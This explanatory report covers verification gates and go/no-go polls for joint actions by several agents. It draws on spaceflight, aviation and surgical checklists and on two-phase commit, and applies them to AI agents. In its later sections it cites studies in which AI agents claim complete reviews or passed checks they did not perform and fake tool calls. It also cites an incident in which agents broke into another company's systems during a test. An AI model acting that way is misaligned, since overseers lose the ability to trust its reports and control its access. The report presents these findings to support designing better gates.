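# Chained verification and go/no-go gating of joint actions by several AI agents

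## What a go/no-go gate over several agents is

A go/no-go gate is a point in a procedure where an action may proceed only if the combined answers to a stated set of checks give the result "go". This report covers gates for joint actions, meaning actions that need several agents to do their parts together and that are hard or impossible to undo. The agents may be people, teams or computer programs. Spaceflight has used such gates since the 1960s, in a procedure called the launch status check. NASA has documented who answers, in what order, and who may call a halt.

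### The launch status check

The space shuttle is the most detailed example. NASA's *The Space Shuttle Launch Team* (1995) describes about 500 people in three groups. The prime launch team ran the countdown and monitored the hardware. Its head, the NASA Test Director, took reports from eleven test conductors, each responsible for a subset of the requirements, such as the orbiter, the payloads or landing operations. Engineers for single systems worked under the test conductors. The lead engineer for liquid hydrogen, for example, had about eight people, each responsible for a portion of the tanks and pipework. The engineering support team, made up of very experienced engineers in a backup control room, monitored the vehicle on similar consoles but could not send commands. The mission management team consisted of senior managers from government and the contractors.

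Each group polled its own members during the final built-in hold, at nine minutes before launch on the countdown clock. The Test Director confirmed that the prime team reported no violation of the launch commit criteria, the written limits within which the vehicle may fly. The head of engineering support confirmed that there was no constraint, and the chairman of the mission management team confirmed that no senior manager had an open issue. The Launch Director received all three results, then polled the managers at Kennedy Space Center. If they agreed, the Launch Director gave permission to the Test Director, who started the last nine minutes of the countdown.

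CNN's *Countdown to the Launch of Discovery* (2005) records the end of such a poll, before the first shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia. The range, which is responsible for public safety along the flight path, reported clear to launch, and the mission commander's position reported go. The Test Director then told the Launch Director, Mike Leinbach, that the launch team was ready to proceed. Leinbach polled the chief engineer, mission assurance, the weather officer, the mission management team, a few others and finally the commander, Eileen Collins, who thus answered at two levels of the same check. He then cleared the launch.

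Far more people could stop a shuttle countdown than could start one. Bob Sieck, a former shuttle launch director, said in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that roughly 150 console engineers gave a go or no-go for their subsystems, and that everybody in the network had the authority to say no-go. A concern held the clock until someone had dealt with it, but did not necessarily cancel the launch. Sieck thought the launch director's real job was to say no when everybody else wanted to go, because "launch fever" sets in as the count runs down.

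NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* describes how a launch countdown could be stopped. Until 31 seconds before launch, a team member could ask the Test Director by voice for a hold, which paused the count. From nine minutes before launch, a team member who wanted a cutoff, which ended the count, called the operator of the ground launch sequencer, the software that ran the final minutes. The Test Director and two other consoles also had hold switches, and the sequencer stopped automatically when a monitored measurement went outside its limits. After the 31-second mark the count could no longer be paused, so pressing any hold switch triggered a cutoff.

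Launch teams for NASA's current Moon rocket use the same hierarchy. NASASpaceflight (2020) described three test conductors, for the Orion spacecraft, the rocket and the ground systems, who report to the Test Director. The Test Director reports to the Launch Director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson. When something goes wrong, the Test Director asks a project engineer to agree or refuse aloud before the team starts on a troubleshooting plan. On 1 April 2026, Blackwell-Thompson's poll returned a unanimous "go" at 6:22 p.m., and the crew lifted off thirteen minutes later, according to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026). NASA also uses these polls during flight. *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) records a "go" poll by the mission management team before the engine burn that sent the crew toward the Moon.

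### The parts of a gate

Any gate over several agents has the same parts. Someone proposes an action, which has conditions, the facts that must hold for it to be safe and ready. A checker is an agent, person or program that examines one or more conditions and returns a verdict, which may be go, no-go or an abstention (the checker made no judgement). A combining rule turns the verdicts into one decision. If the decision is go, the agents commit, which makes the action binding and puts it into effect. Otherwise they abort.

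Take an invented case from computing. A company must move its customer database to a new format at 02:00, when few customers are awake. Four AI agents, programs that run on language models and can operate other software, share the work:

- The schema agent converts the records. ("Schema" is the usual word for the layout of a database.) It checks that every field of the old format has a place in the new one, and that a trial conversion on a copy lost nothing.
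- The application agent switches over the programs that read and write the database. It checks that their new versions understand the new format.
- The traffic agent holds back customers' orders during the move. It checks that no order is half written when the conversion starts.
- The backup agent keeps the means of recovery. It checks that a complete copy from the same night exists and that a test restoration from it worked.

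| Part | Shuttle launch | Database move |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Lift off in today's window | Convert and switch over at 02:00 |
| Conditions | Launch commit criteria met, no open issues | The four conditions above |
| Checkers | Engineers, test conductors, managers | The four agents |
| Verdicts | Spoken answers | Messages |
| Combining rule | All must agree | All must agree |
| Commit | Ignition of the solid boosters | The live switch to the new format |
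| Abort | Hold, cutoff, another day | Old format stays in service, another night |

Both columns use the all-must-agree rule, under which the action proceeds only if every checker says go. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005) required this for missions on commercial rockets. About five minutes before launch, every party in the poll had to state "go", and once the terminal count had begun nobody could waive a mandatory constraint. Similarly, in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), a design for groups of language-model agents, a human may approve a different action or change a rule, but human approval does not change the result of a failed check.

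Conditions can change in the time that always separates the verdicts from the commit. A go from the backup agent at 01:40 is of little use if the disk with the copy fails at 01:55. The Artemis II team dealt with this by keeping the power to stop the countdown, though its options narrowed as launch approached. At six minutes before launch it could wait out most of the launch window, and between six minutes and ninety seconds it could pause for up to three minutes. Once the automated launch sequencer had taken over, at about half a minute, any stop ended the attempt for the day. Software can do better by checking again at the moment of commit. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which concerns the authority of AI agents to make lasting changes, treats the early check as provisional and has the receiving system repeat it under a lock, so that nothing can change between check and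 commit. *Janus* (2026), a system that gates agents' steps, has one route that refuses any plan in which the verdict on an irreversible step would come too late to stop it. Through its programming kit, though, such a step can still run before the gate has decided.

### Poll, chain and committee

Checkers can deliver their verdicts in different ways. In a poll, a coordinator asks each checker for its verdict. In a chain, the checkers act in sequence, and each passes something to the next, such as a verdict, a summary or the work itself. In a committee, all the checkers judge at once, and none sees another's verdict before giving its own.

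The launch status check combines a poll with a chain. Someone takes a poll at each level, and the reports pass from console engineer to test conductor to Test Director to Launch Director, getting shorter along the way. Leinbach heard one sentence on behalf of the whole launch team, and he could not have told from it whether every reading was comfortably within limits or one was only just inside. A poll can also become a chain unintentionally. NASASpaceflight reported that everyone on the Artemis launch team is connected to a command channel, and a station that answers late in a poll on such a channel has already heard other stations say go.

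The four database agents could work in any of these ways. A coordinating program might ask each of them at 01:50. The schema agent might instead send its report to the application agent, which adds its own and passes both to the traffic agent. The traffic agent adds its report and passes all three to the backup agent, which makes the final decision. Or all four might read the whole plan separately and vote. These arrangements differ in how much each agent knows of the others' opinions when it gives its own.

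### Divided checks and repeated checks

Checks are divided when each checker examines a different condition, so only one checker may be in a position to see a given danger. They are repeated when several checkers examine the same condition, so one may catch what another missed. A long poll can make divided checks look like repeated ones. If fifteen stations each report "go" for their own system, the station that monitors hydrogen may be the only one that has checked for a leaking hydrogen valve, and the other fourteen reports then give no information about the valve.

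Suppose each database agent misses one fault in twenty (a made-up figure). With divided checks, a fault in the conversion script gets past the gate one time in twenty, because only the schema agent examines the script. Adding a fifth agent to watch the electricity supply does not change that. If the application agent also examined the script, and its misses were independent of the schema agent's, the fault would get past one time in 400. But checkers often miss the same faults, so the fault could get past more often than that. Repeating a check is also not always the better use of an agent, because if all four examine the script, none is left to check the backup.

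The shuttle team did both. Its test conductors divided the vehicle among themselves, while the engineering support team served as what NASA called an "extra set of eyes" on the systems. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Sieck explains that console engineers checked whether a reading was within limits, while support engineers checked whether the same reading was "within family", meaning similar to readings from the system's earlier runs. A pressure can be within its limits and still unlike any the system has shown before. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, similarly writes that a software check catches more when it examines the work in another form, such as a screenshot of the running program instead of a second reading of its code.

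### False go, false no-go and silence

A gate can err by issuing a go for an action that is unsafe or not ready (a false go) or a no-go for an action that is safe and ready (a false no-go).

The harm a false go does to the company depends on which agent gave it. If the schema agent was wrong, the conversion drops or garbles customer records. If the application agent was wrong, the shop's programs cannot read their own data in the morning. If the traffic agent was wrong, some orders end up half in one format and half in the other. A false go from the backup agent may do no harm that night, because nobody needs a backup while everything else works, but it turns any other agent's mistake into a permanent loss. A false no-go usually causes only a night's delay and some irritation, but waiting can also add risk. Sieck pointed out that the longer a shuttle sat on the pad with its systems running,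 waiting for slightly better weather, the more likely a new glitch became.

Both worries came up on the afternoon of the Artemis II launch. At 5 p.m. the range had trouble communicating with the flight termination system, which lets the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. The team treated missing proof as a no-go, and NASA stated that the launch would not go ahead without assurance that the system would work. Engineers devised a test and resolved the problem by 5:15. Later, a battery sensor in the launch abort system showed a higher temperature than expected. The engineers concluded that the sensor was probably at fault and carried on, which avoids a false no-go if they were right but produces a false go if they were wrong.

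A gate is fail-closed if it treats a missing, late or unreadable verdict as a no-go. An abstention differs from silence because the checker reports that it made no judgement, but under the all-must-agree rule it also blocks the action. Some gates for AI agents instead favour letting the action proceed when the checker is unsure. *Think Before You Act* (2026) places a check before each call with which an agent changes data. A judging model answers questions about the proposed call, and an answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent or less; otherwise it counts as "yes". An agent that judges a flagged call to be correct may submit it again. This leniency might be reasonable for a step that somebody can reverse the next morning, but it would be an odd choice for the 02:00 database operation.

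### Why AI agents raise the matter anew

A company that runs AI agents can start a hundred more checkers in minutes, at little cost, whereas NASA could not add a hundred trained engineers to a launch team overnight. But a long chain of AI checkers can protect less than it appears to, because the copies may all run on one language model and so tend to miss the same things. Their verdicts have direct consequences, because agents use software tools to take actions such as issuing refunds, deleting files and rewriting databases.

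Some evidence suggests that agents without a gate commit too early. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) ran the standard agents of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and classed 60 of 540 episodes (11.1 percent) as premature commitments. In the airline tasks the share was 19.3 percent. Those tasks are designed to tempt the agent into granting requests that the airline's policy forbids, and the models, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, are old, so the figure is a poor guide to how often today's agents would do this in ordinary work. When the experimenters switched gates on, the gates did not behave as expected, so adding a gate does not guarantee that it works.

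No single literature covers the subject. Meiklejohn complained in April 2026 that papers on verification protocols for multi-agent systems hardly existed, although verification failures made up 23.5 percent of the failures observed across seven such systems. Designs like *Janus* have begun to fill the gap, but they mostly concern how to guard a step, and much less how far to trust several verdicts together. One has to go to older fields for that. Spaceflight and aviation have go/no-go polls, checklists and accident inquiries. Distributed computing has protocols for several machines to make a change together or not at all. Reliability engineers study why safeguards fail at the same moment, and economists study how people decide in sequence when they can see earlier choices. Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure how often AI checkers make the same mistakes.

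## Checklists and written criteria for a go

An answer of "ready" in a poll is more useful if written criteria, such as launch commit criteria, define it beforehand and the checkers use a checklist to go through the conditions one at a time.

### From "ready?" to a written limit

A rule against launching when it is too cold needs to specify which temperature matters and when. In the later years of the space shuttle programme, NASA's rules set numerical limits. Before propellant loading began, the average temperature over 24 hours had to be at least 41°F (5°C). After that, a table set the minimum between 36°F (2°C) and 48°F (9°C), depending on wind and humidity. At 35°F or below, the shuttle could not launch at all. The team also stopped the count if the temperature stayed above 99°F (37°C) for more than 30 minutes.

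Unlike "too cold", these rules specify what the team measures, over what period, against what limit and at which stage of the countdown. Some also specify how long a no-go lasts. For example, lightning within ten nautical miles of the pad or the flight path delays a Falcon 9 launch by 30 minutes, so the team doesn't have to judge whether the storm has passed. Limits may also vary with circumstances. The shuttle could normally launch in winds of up to 34 knots, but the limit could be as low as 20 knots for some wind directions.

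Choosing the numbers still takes judgement, but engineers who set a limit months ahead can argue about it with the test data in front of them, before they know which answer will be convenient. During a countdown, everybody knows which answer their colleagues want, and Sieck's "launch fever" sets in. A written limit also lets a non-specialist check a verdict, since anyone can see that a reading of 34°F breaks the rule. But a limit covers only the dangers that the people who set it thought of, which is one reason to keep people like the shuttle's support engineers, who looked for unusual readings even within the limits.

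### How a cockpit checklist works

Pilots set dozens of switches and levers before a flight, mostly the same way every time, and use a checklist to catch any they forgot. Northwest Flight 255 crashed at Detroit in 1987 and Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, both just after take-off. Neither crew had extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. At the hearing on the Detroit crash, Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher, testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist.

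For their NASA study *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) watched 42 crews on 72 flights from the cockpit's observer seat, without telling the crews what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched databases of accidents and incidents. The work was qualitative, so it gives no error rates.

*Cockpit Checklists*, the shorter journal version that Degani and Wiener published in 1993, distinguishes two ways of running a checklist. With a do-list, the pilots read each item and set the switch before moving to the next. With challenge-and-response, they first set up the cockpit from memory and then take out the list. One pilot reads an item aloud, and the other looks at the control and replies with its state. If a radio call interrupts pilots using a do-list and they resume a line too far down, the switch they skipped may stay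 wrong. Challenge-and-response gives them a second chance to get each item right, because the list comes after a complete set-up. Degani and Wiener call this "set-up redundancy", and most airlines used challenge-and-response.

The second pilot adds what they call mutual redundancy, since each pilot can see whether the other has the item right. This only works if both of them look. In some cockpits the pilot who read the challenges never raised his eyes from the card, so only one person was verifying anything. The pilot flying often gave the proper reply the moment he heard the challenge, especially on a busy approach to landing. He was then answering from his memory of having set the switch. When both happened together, the crew still had two voices and a completed list, but neither pilot had looked at the control. (Whether people look less carefully because a colleague is also checking is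 a further question, which belongs with the research on double-checking.)

In a Delta cockpit voice recording, the second officer called "flaps" and the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light". That reply should have meant that he had read the flap handle's position, the indicator dial and the slat light. Investigators measured less than a second between the challenge and the reply, too little time to look at all three. He may not have been careless in any ordinary sense, since many of the pilots whom Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correct and answered accordingly.

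Their design guidelines follow from such observations:

- The reply should state the value or position of the item. A pilot who had reported an incident complained that "checked" and "set" come too easily, and proposed replies such as "Altimeters—30.10".
- The pilot should touch or point at the control while answering.
- The most critical items should come near the top, because an interruption becomes more likely as the list goes on.
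- The last item should be a call that the list is complete.
- Designers should divide long lists. Some older aircraft had as many as 76 items before engine start.
- A few items that could cause an accident on their own, which pilots call "killer items", should appear more than once if their settings may change while the aircraft taxis.

Degani and Wiener admit that some of these guidelines conflict, since repeating items makes a list longer and crews skimp on long lists. The Delta exchange also shows a limit to the first guideline. The first officer did state values, but fifteen was presumably the flap setting he expected to say. An altimeter setting changes with the weather, so it is probably harder to recite from habit.

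### The surgical checklist

Studies of surgery provide the numbers that the cockpit research lacks. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through in stages before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The pause before the incision is a go/no-go gate at which the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse confirm the patient, the site and the procedure aloud.

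Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. Between the 3,733 patients treated before its introduction and the 3,955 treated afterwards, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals in a province that had made such checklists mandatory. They compared about 109,000 procedures in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in a three-month period afterwards. The adjusted rate of death within 30 days went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate hardly changed.

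One explanation is that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued this in an editorial published with the Ontario study. A hospital required to use the checklist can report that its staff completed it, even if they did so without stopping to talk. The hospitals in the earlier trial had chosen to take part and had help introducing the checklist.

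The first trial may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so any other improvement in those hospitals during the year would have been credited to the checklist, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were collecting data. Ontario also started with fewer deaths, so it had less room to improve. The Ontario result is compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the first trial.

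The two studies cannot show which of these mattered most. They also don't show how much a checklist helps when people carry out every item, because a completed form is poor evidence that they did.

### Items skipped, and items answered without looking

Finding out whether pilots carry out checklist items requires an observer in the cockpit. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, himself an airline pilot, watched from the jumpseat and tried to record every departure from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, of which 194 concerned checklists, or about three per flight. Thirty-one flights had two or fewer checklist deviations, while the other 29 had between three and thirteen.

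The checklist deviations fell into six types, here in order of frequency:

1. The crew skipped the set-up from memory and used the list as a do-list (48 cases).
2. A pilot answered without looking at the item.
3. The crew omitted an item, or performed it wrongly or incompletely.
4. The crew began the checklist at a bad moment.
5. The crew ran the checklist from memory.
6. The crew never began it.

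Using the list as a do-list and answering without looking made up nearly half of all checklist deviations. Both are hard to notice from outside because the crew still says the right words in the right order. Crews caught only 14 percent of all checklist deviations and one of the 48 do-list cases. Across all types of deviation, captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers who were monitoring caught 12.1 percent.

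One airline's checklists had 197 items, each with several ways to go wrong, and Dismukes and Berman estimated that pilots deviated on probably well under one percent of the opportunities. In the flights whose consequences they examined, 89 percent of deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. The single observer judged whether a pilot was looking by the direction of the pilot's head, so he will have missed some cases and wrongly counted others.

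In rare cases, a missed checklist item can lead to many deaths. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, apparently after maintenance. The crew missed the setting during their preflight procedures, the before-start checklist and the after-take-off checklist. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died when the plane ran out of fuel and crashed.

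*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article on the study, describes how a pilot might experience such a miss. The pilot glances over a panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When the first officer calls "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at the landing altitude selector and replies "Set". He has checked only one of the eight controls, but his reply covers them all. Dismukes and Berman therefore recommend that airlines minimize checklist items with several components and specify a reply for each component.

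### What a program can decide and what needs judgement

If a condition has a threshold and a computer program can read the quantity, the program will compare the two the same way every time rather than answer from habit. But many conditions for a joint action by AI agents lack a threshold or a quantity that a program can read, and somebody has to decide which conditions a program may settle.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposed design for language-model agents, uses ordinary program logic to check whatever a rule can express, such as whether a text matches a pattern, whether a value belongs to a permitted set, or whether code passes its tests. If the work passes these checks, a language model then answers a single question that no such rule can. A separate controller enforces both verdicts, so the agent that did the work cannot treat a rejection as optional.

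In a pilot study, the experimenters gave a small model (8 billion parameters) questions that needed four linked look-ups. Without checks, it answered none of ten, and every run continued until it hit a limit. With checks but no separate planning step, it answered eight of ten and abstained on the other two. Program checks produced eight of the nine observed corrections. This is encouraging for checks that need little computation, but it is very little evidence, because the study had only 47 runs on five distinct questions and used a model far weaker than those that companies use. The experimenters had also changed how the agent's loop handled repeated actions and unreadable output, and they could not separate the effect of this change from that of the checks.

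For the database move, a program can count the rows in the copy and the original, search for half-written orders, and list every field of the old format that has no counterpart in the new one. Whether the old field "customer notes" belongs in the new field "delivery instructions" depends on what people have typed into it over the years, so a model has to read some examples and judge. A company can often reduce the need for such judgment beforehand. If someone settles the disputed fields a week earlier and writes down the mapping, then on the night of the move the agent only has to check that the conversion follows it.

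As Afoud and Wu note, a program check passes anything that is wrong in a way its rule does not express. A row count will pass a copy that has the right number of rows even if they are all from last week. A program can also fail without reporting an error. Both Northwest 255 and Delta 1141 carried an automatic warning for a wrong take-off configuration, and neither warning alerted the crew. Investigators traced Delta's failure to a faulty component but never found out why Northwest's warning had failed. The crews had no way to tell whether the warning was silent because the configuration was correct or because the system was broken, so a program that checks a condition should have to report explicitly when the condition is met.

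### When AI agents report checks they did not make

AI agents skip and misreport checks in some of the same ways pilots do. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists failure modes for groups of language-model agents. Three concern verification: the agents stop too early, check nothing or only part of the work, or check it and reach the wrong verdict.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied the list to 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems. A run could show several modes. They found early stopping in 22 runs, missing or incomplete verification in 44, and incorrect verification in 44. Of the 44 runs with incorrect verification, the verifier approved something an agent had made up in 16 and missed a wrong decision in another 16. In six, it worked from a task description that had been garbled before it arrived, so it may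 have correctly checked the wrong task.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified. A language model did all the labelling, no human annotators checked it, and the sample contains only failures. The results may therefore illustrate how verification goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

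In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents skip part of a review without saying so. They gave twelve models five review tasks, usually with 20 runs per task. One task was to review 221 files and give a go or no-go on releasing a payments service. They had planted defects in the files, such as a function that checked the user's permission for only the first account in a batch. Every set of files fitted within each model's context window, and the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

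A file counted as read if the agent, or a helper agent it had called, had seen even one line that occurred in no other file. Even by this lenient test, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. A judging model then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
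| Left files unread and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

So four in five of the incomplete reviews misled the reader about their coverage. Although the agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, their admission would have given a gate something to act on, which a false claim of completeness does not.

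Six of the models also ran under two conditions, one requiring them to share the reading with helper agents and one forbidding it. With helpers, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. Overall, helpers still reduced the number of misleading reviews from about 276 to about 183.

The 68 percent is not a general rate for AI agents. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly on one company's model. But eight of the twelve models were commercial ones running in their makers' own software (the other four, all open-weight, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code), and nobody had sabotaged the agents' tools or told them to cheat. A release check over a few hundred files is also close to what a company might ask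 of a checker.

A model can read everything and still give the wrong verdict. When the experimenters gave a model only the file with a faulty step in a mathematical proof and asked for a sign-off, some runs approved it and restated the faulty step in its correct form. These runs described the expected proof instead of the one in the file, much as a pilot can see a switch in its usual position when it is set differently.

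*AgentLens* (2026) reports similar behaviour outside file reviews. In at least 10 of a set of 32 reviews of coding agents' work, the agents had failed to carry out the required verification. Some agents claimed that all checks had passed when some had failed or the tools to run them were missing, and others ran narrower checks than the instructions required.

The software around the checker can also turn a failed check into a go. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which a second company's agent reviews the first agent's answer. The program had accepted reviews as successful although the reviewer had received only part of the text. In another case, the reviewer's process had ended with an error but left behind a well-formed verdict, which the program counted as complete. After Xu and Chen repaired the handling of partial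 text, the same truncated inputs failed as they should. A fail-closed gate must therefore confirm that the checker received all of its material, finished its work normally and returned a readable "go".

### A written go condition for the backup agent

The backup agent's task in the database move is to confirm that a complete copy from the same night exists and that a test restoration from it worked. As it stands, an agent could answer that with the equivalent of "Set". A written version might look like this, with invented figures:

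| Part | Backup agent, database move at 02:00 |
|---|---|
| Copy | Started after midnight tonight; contains all 212 tables |
| Restoration | Full restoration from this copy to a spare server, without errors, in at most 60 minutes |
| Comparison | The copy and the restored database have the same row count in every table; 1,000 customer records, chosen at random by the coordinating program, are identical |
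| Later changes | The log of changes since the copy has no gaps |
| Evidence to attach | Fingerprint of the copy (a short code computed from its contents); the spare server's own restoration log; both lists of row counts; the result for each of the 1,000 records; the latest entry in the change log |
| Left to judgement | Whether any warning in the restoration log matters; the agent quotes each warning and gives its reason |
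| Go | Every limit met and all evidence attached |
| No-go | Any limit missed |
| Abstention | The agent could not complete a check, and names the check |
| Expiry | The go lapses at 02:05; at the moment of commit the coordinating program checks the fingerprint and the change log again |

A proper reply at 01:50 would read: "Copy started 00:10. 212 of 212 tables restored in 41 minutes. 0 of 1,000 records differ. Change log complete to 01:48. No warnings." These values change from night to night, so the agent cannot repeat yesterday's answer, but it could invent them. To catch invented values, the coordinating program takes the log directly from the spare server, where the agent has no write permission, and compares it with the reply.

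The agent's own record of its actions would be weaker evidence than the server's log, because agents can fake it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. If the backup agent restores 209 tables, assumes the last three are fine and reports 212, the server's log will still show 209, and the coordinating program will return a no-go.

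## Passing readiness along the chain and acting together

Even when each of the four database agents has good grounds for a go, they still have to turn four reports into one action. A crash or a lost message at the wrong moment could leave the application agent running new programs on a database still in the old format. Database designers faced the same problem when a single change began to involve several machines.

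### Two-phase commit

A transaction is a group of changes that a database must make completely or not at all. A bank transfer, for example, takes money from one account and adds it to another. If the two accounts are on different machines, either both machines must make their changes or neither must. Jim Gray described the usual solution, two-phase commit, in 1978. *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of a 1987 textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, sets out the steps. In two-phase commit, one program acts as the coordinator and the others are participants.

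1. The coordinator asks every participant to vote.
2. Each participant votes yes or no. One that votes no drops the transaction at once.
3. If all the votes are yes, including the coordinator's own, the coordinator decides to commit and tells everybody. Otherwise it tells the participants that voted yes to abort.
4. Each participant that voted yes waits for the decision and carries it out.

The combining rule is the all-must-agree rule, and the gate is fail-closed: if a vote does not arrive in time, the coordinator aborts.

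A yes vote commits a participant to more than a "go" commits an engineer to in a launch poll. The participant promises that it will be able to carry out the transaction whenever the decision arrives, even if it crashes and restarts first. Before voting, it saves its changes to storage that survives a crash and commonly locks the data so that nothing else can change it. After voting yes, it may not abort on its own. A yes from the traffic agent at 01:58 would mean that no order is half written and that no new one will start until the agent receives the decision. The backup agent can report only that the copy was good when it checked, because it cannot promise that its disk will keep working.

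The protocol ensures that the participants agree, not that their decision is correct. *Distributed Recovery* assumes that a machine either works correctly or stops, so the theory doesn't cover a participant that votes yes by mistake. If the schema agent votes yes on a faulty conversion script, all four agents will commit the faulty change.

### Passing the vote along a line

In the linear form of two-phase commit, each participant talks only to its neighbours. Suppose the four agents stand in the order schema, application, traffic, backup:

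1. The schema agent sends its vote to the application agent.
2. The application agent sends yes to the traffic agent if it received a yes and its own vote is also yes. Otherwise it sends no.
3. The traffic agent does the same and sends the result to the backup agent.
4. The backup agent now has all it needs. If it received a yes and votes yes itself, it decides to commit, and it sends the decision back to the traffic agent.
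5. The traffic agent passes the decision to the application agent.
6. The application agent passes it to the schema agent.

The single yes that reaches the backup agent represents three yes votes. If the backup agent receives a no, it can't tell which of the others objected or why, so a practical design would attach the reason.

This takes six messages. If the schema agent instead acts as a central coordinator, it sends three requests, receives three votes and sends three decisions, which makes nine. But the central form is faster, because the three messages of each kind can travel at the same time. *Distributed Recovery* measures speed in rounds, where a round is the longest time a message needs to arrive. With *n* participants besides the coordinator, and so *n* = 3 here, the counts when nothing fails are:

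| Arrangement | Messages | Four agents | Rounds | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | 3*n* | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Linear | 2*n* | 6 | 2*n* | 6 |
| Linear votes, last agent sends the decision to all at once | 2*n* | 6 | *n* + 1 | 4 |
| Every participant sends its vote to all the others | *n*² + *n* | 12 | 2 | 2 |

A separate coordinating program would make *n* equal to 4, so the central form would need twelve messages and the linear form eight.

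For AI agents, the messages matter less than the checks before each vote. If four agents each need two minutes for their checks and each starts only when the previous agent's yes arrives, the chain takes eight minutes, while a central poll in which all four work at once takes two. The agents in the chain could check in advance, but their verdicts would then be older at the time of the decision.

An agent's position in the line also determines how long it waits. The schema agent votes in the first message and learns the decision in the sixth. The traffic agent votes in the third message and learns the decision in the fourth. The backup agent never waits, because it decides as it votes. An agent whose waiting does harm should therefore be placed near the end. In this example that agent is the traffic agent, since customers cannot complete an order while it waits.

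### When an agent crashes after voting yes

*Distributed Recovery* calls the time from a participant's yes vote until it learns the decision the uncertainty period. A crash before this period is harmless, because a participant that has not voted yes can abort on its own, but a crash during the period is difficult to handle.

Suppose the schema agent is the central coordinator and the traffic agent crashes just after voting yes. The schema agent has its three yes votes, so it commits, and the application and backup agents follow. When the traffic agent restarts, it reads its log, a record on storage that survived the crash. If the log holds a decision, the agent carries it out. If the log holds neither a decision nor a yes vote, the agent can safely abort, because the protocol requires a participant to log its yes vote before sending it. If the log holds a yes vote but no decision, the agent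 cannot determine the decision alone and has to ask another agent.

A language-model agent needs to keep such a log outside the model. If it restarts with an empty context, it will have no memory of its promises and might let orders through again. The log should also list the locks the agent held, so that the agent can take them again before accepting new work.

The restarted traffic agent asks every other agent it can reach. If one of them knows the decision, the traffic agent follows it. If one has not voted yet, that agent can still abort, which cancels the action for everyone. But if all the agents it reaches have voted yes and are also waiting, none of them can decide until somebody repairs a machine or a connection.

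Agents can get stuck waiting when the coordinator fails. Suppose the schema agent, as coordinator, collects three yes votes, writes "commit" in its log, tells the application agent, and then crashes. The application agent switches its programs over and then loses its network connection. The traffic and backup agents can now reach only each other. If they abort, programs that expect the new format will receive orders in the old one. If they commit, they could be wrong, because they can't tell whether the application agent voted yes or no. So they wait, which also delays customers.

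One remedy is three-phase commit, which adds a step before the decision. The coordinator first tells all participants that every vote was yes, collects their acknowledgements, and only then tells them to commit. This ensures that no machine commits while a working participant is still uncertain. If the coordinator crashes and all the survivors are uncertain, they can safely abort because no machine has committed. The scheme works when machines crash but not when the network splits, because the two halves may decide differently. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman knew of hardly any system that used it, since two-phase commit rarely blocks in practice.

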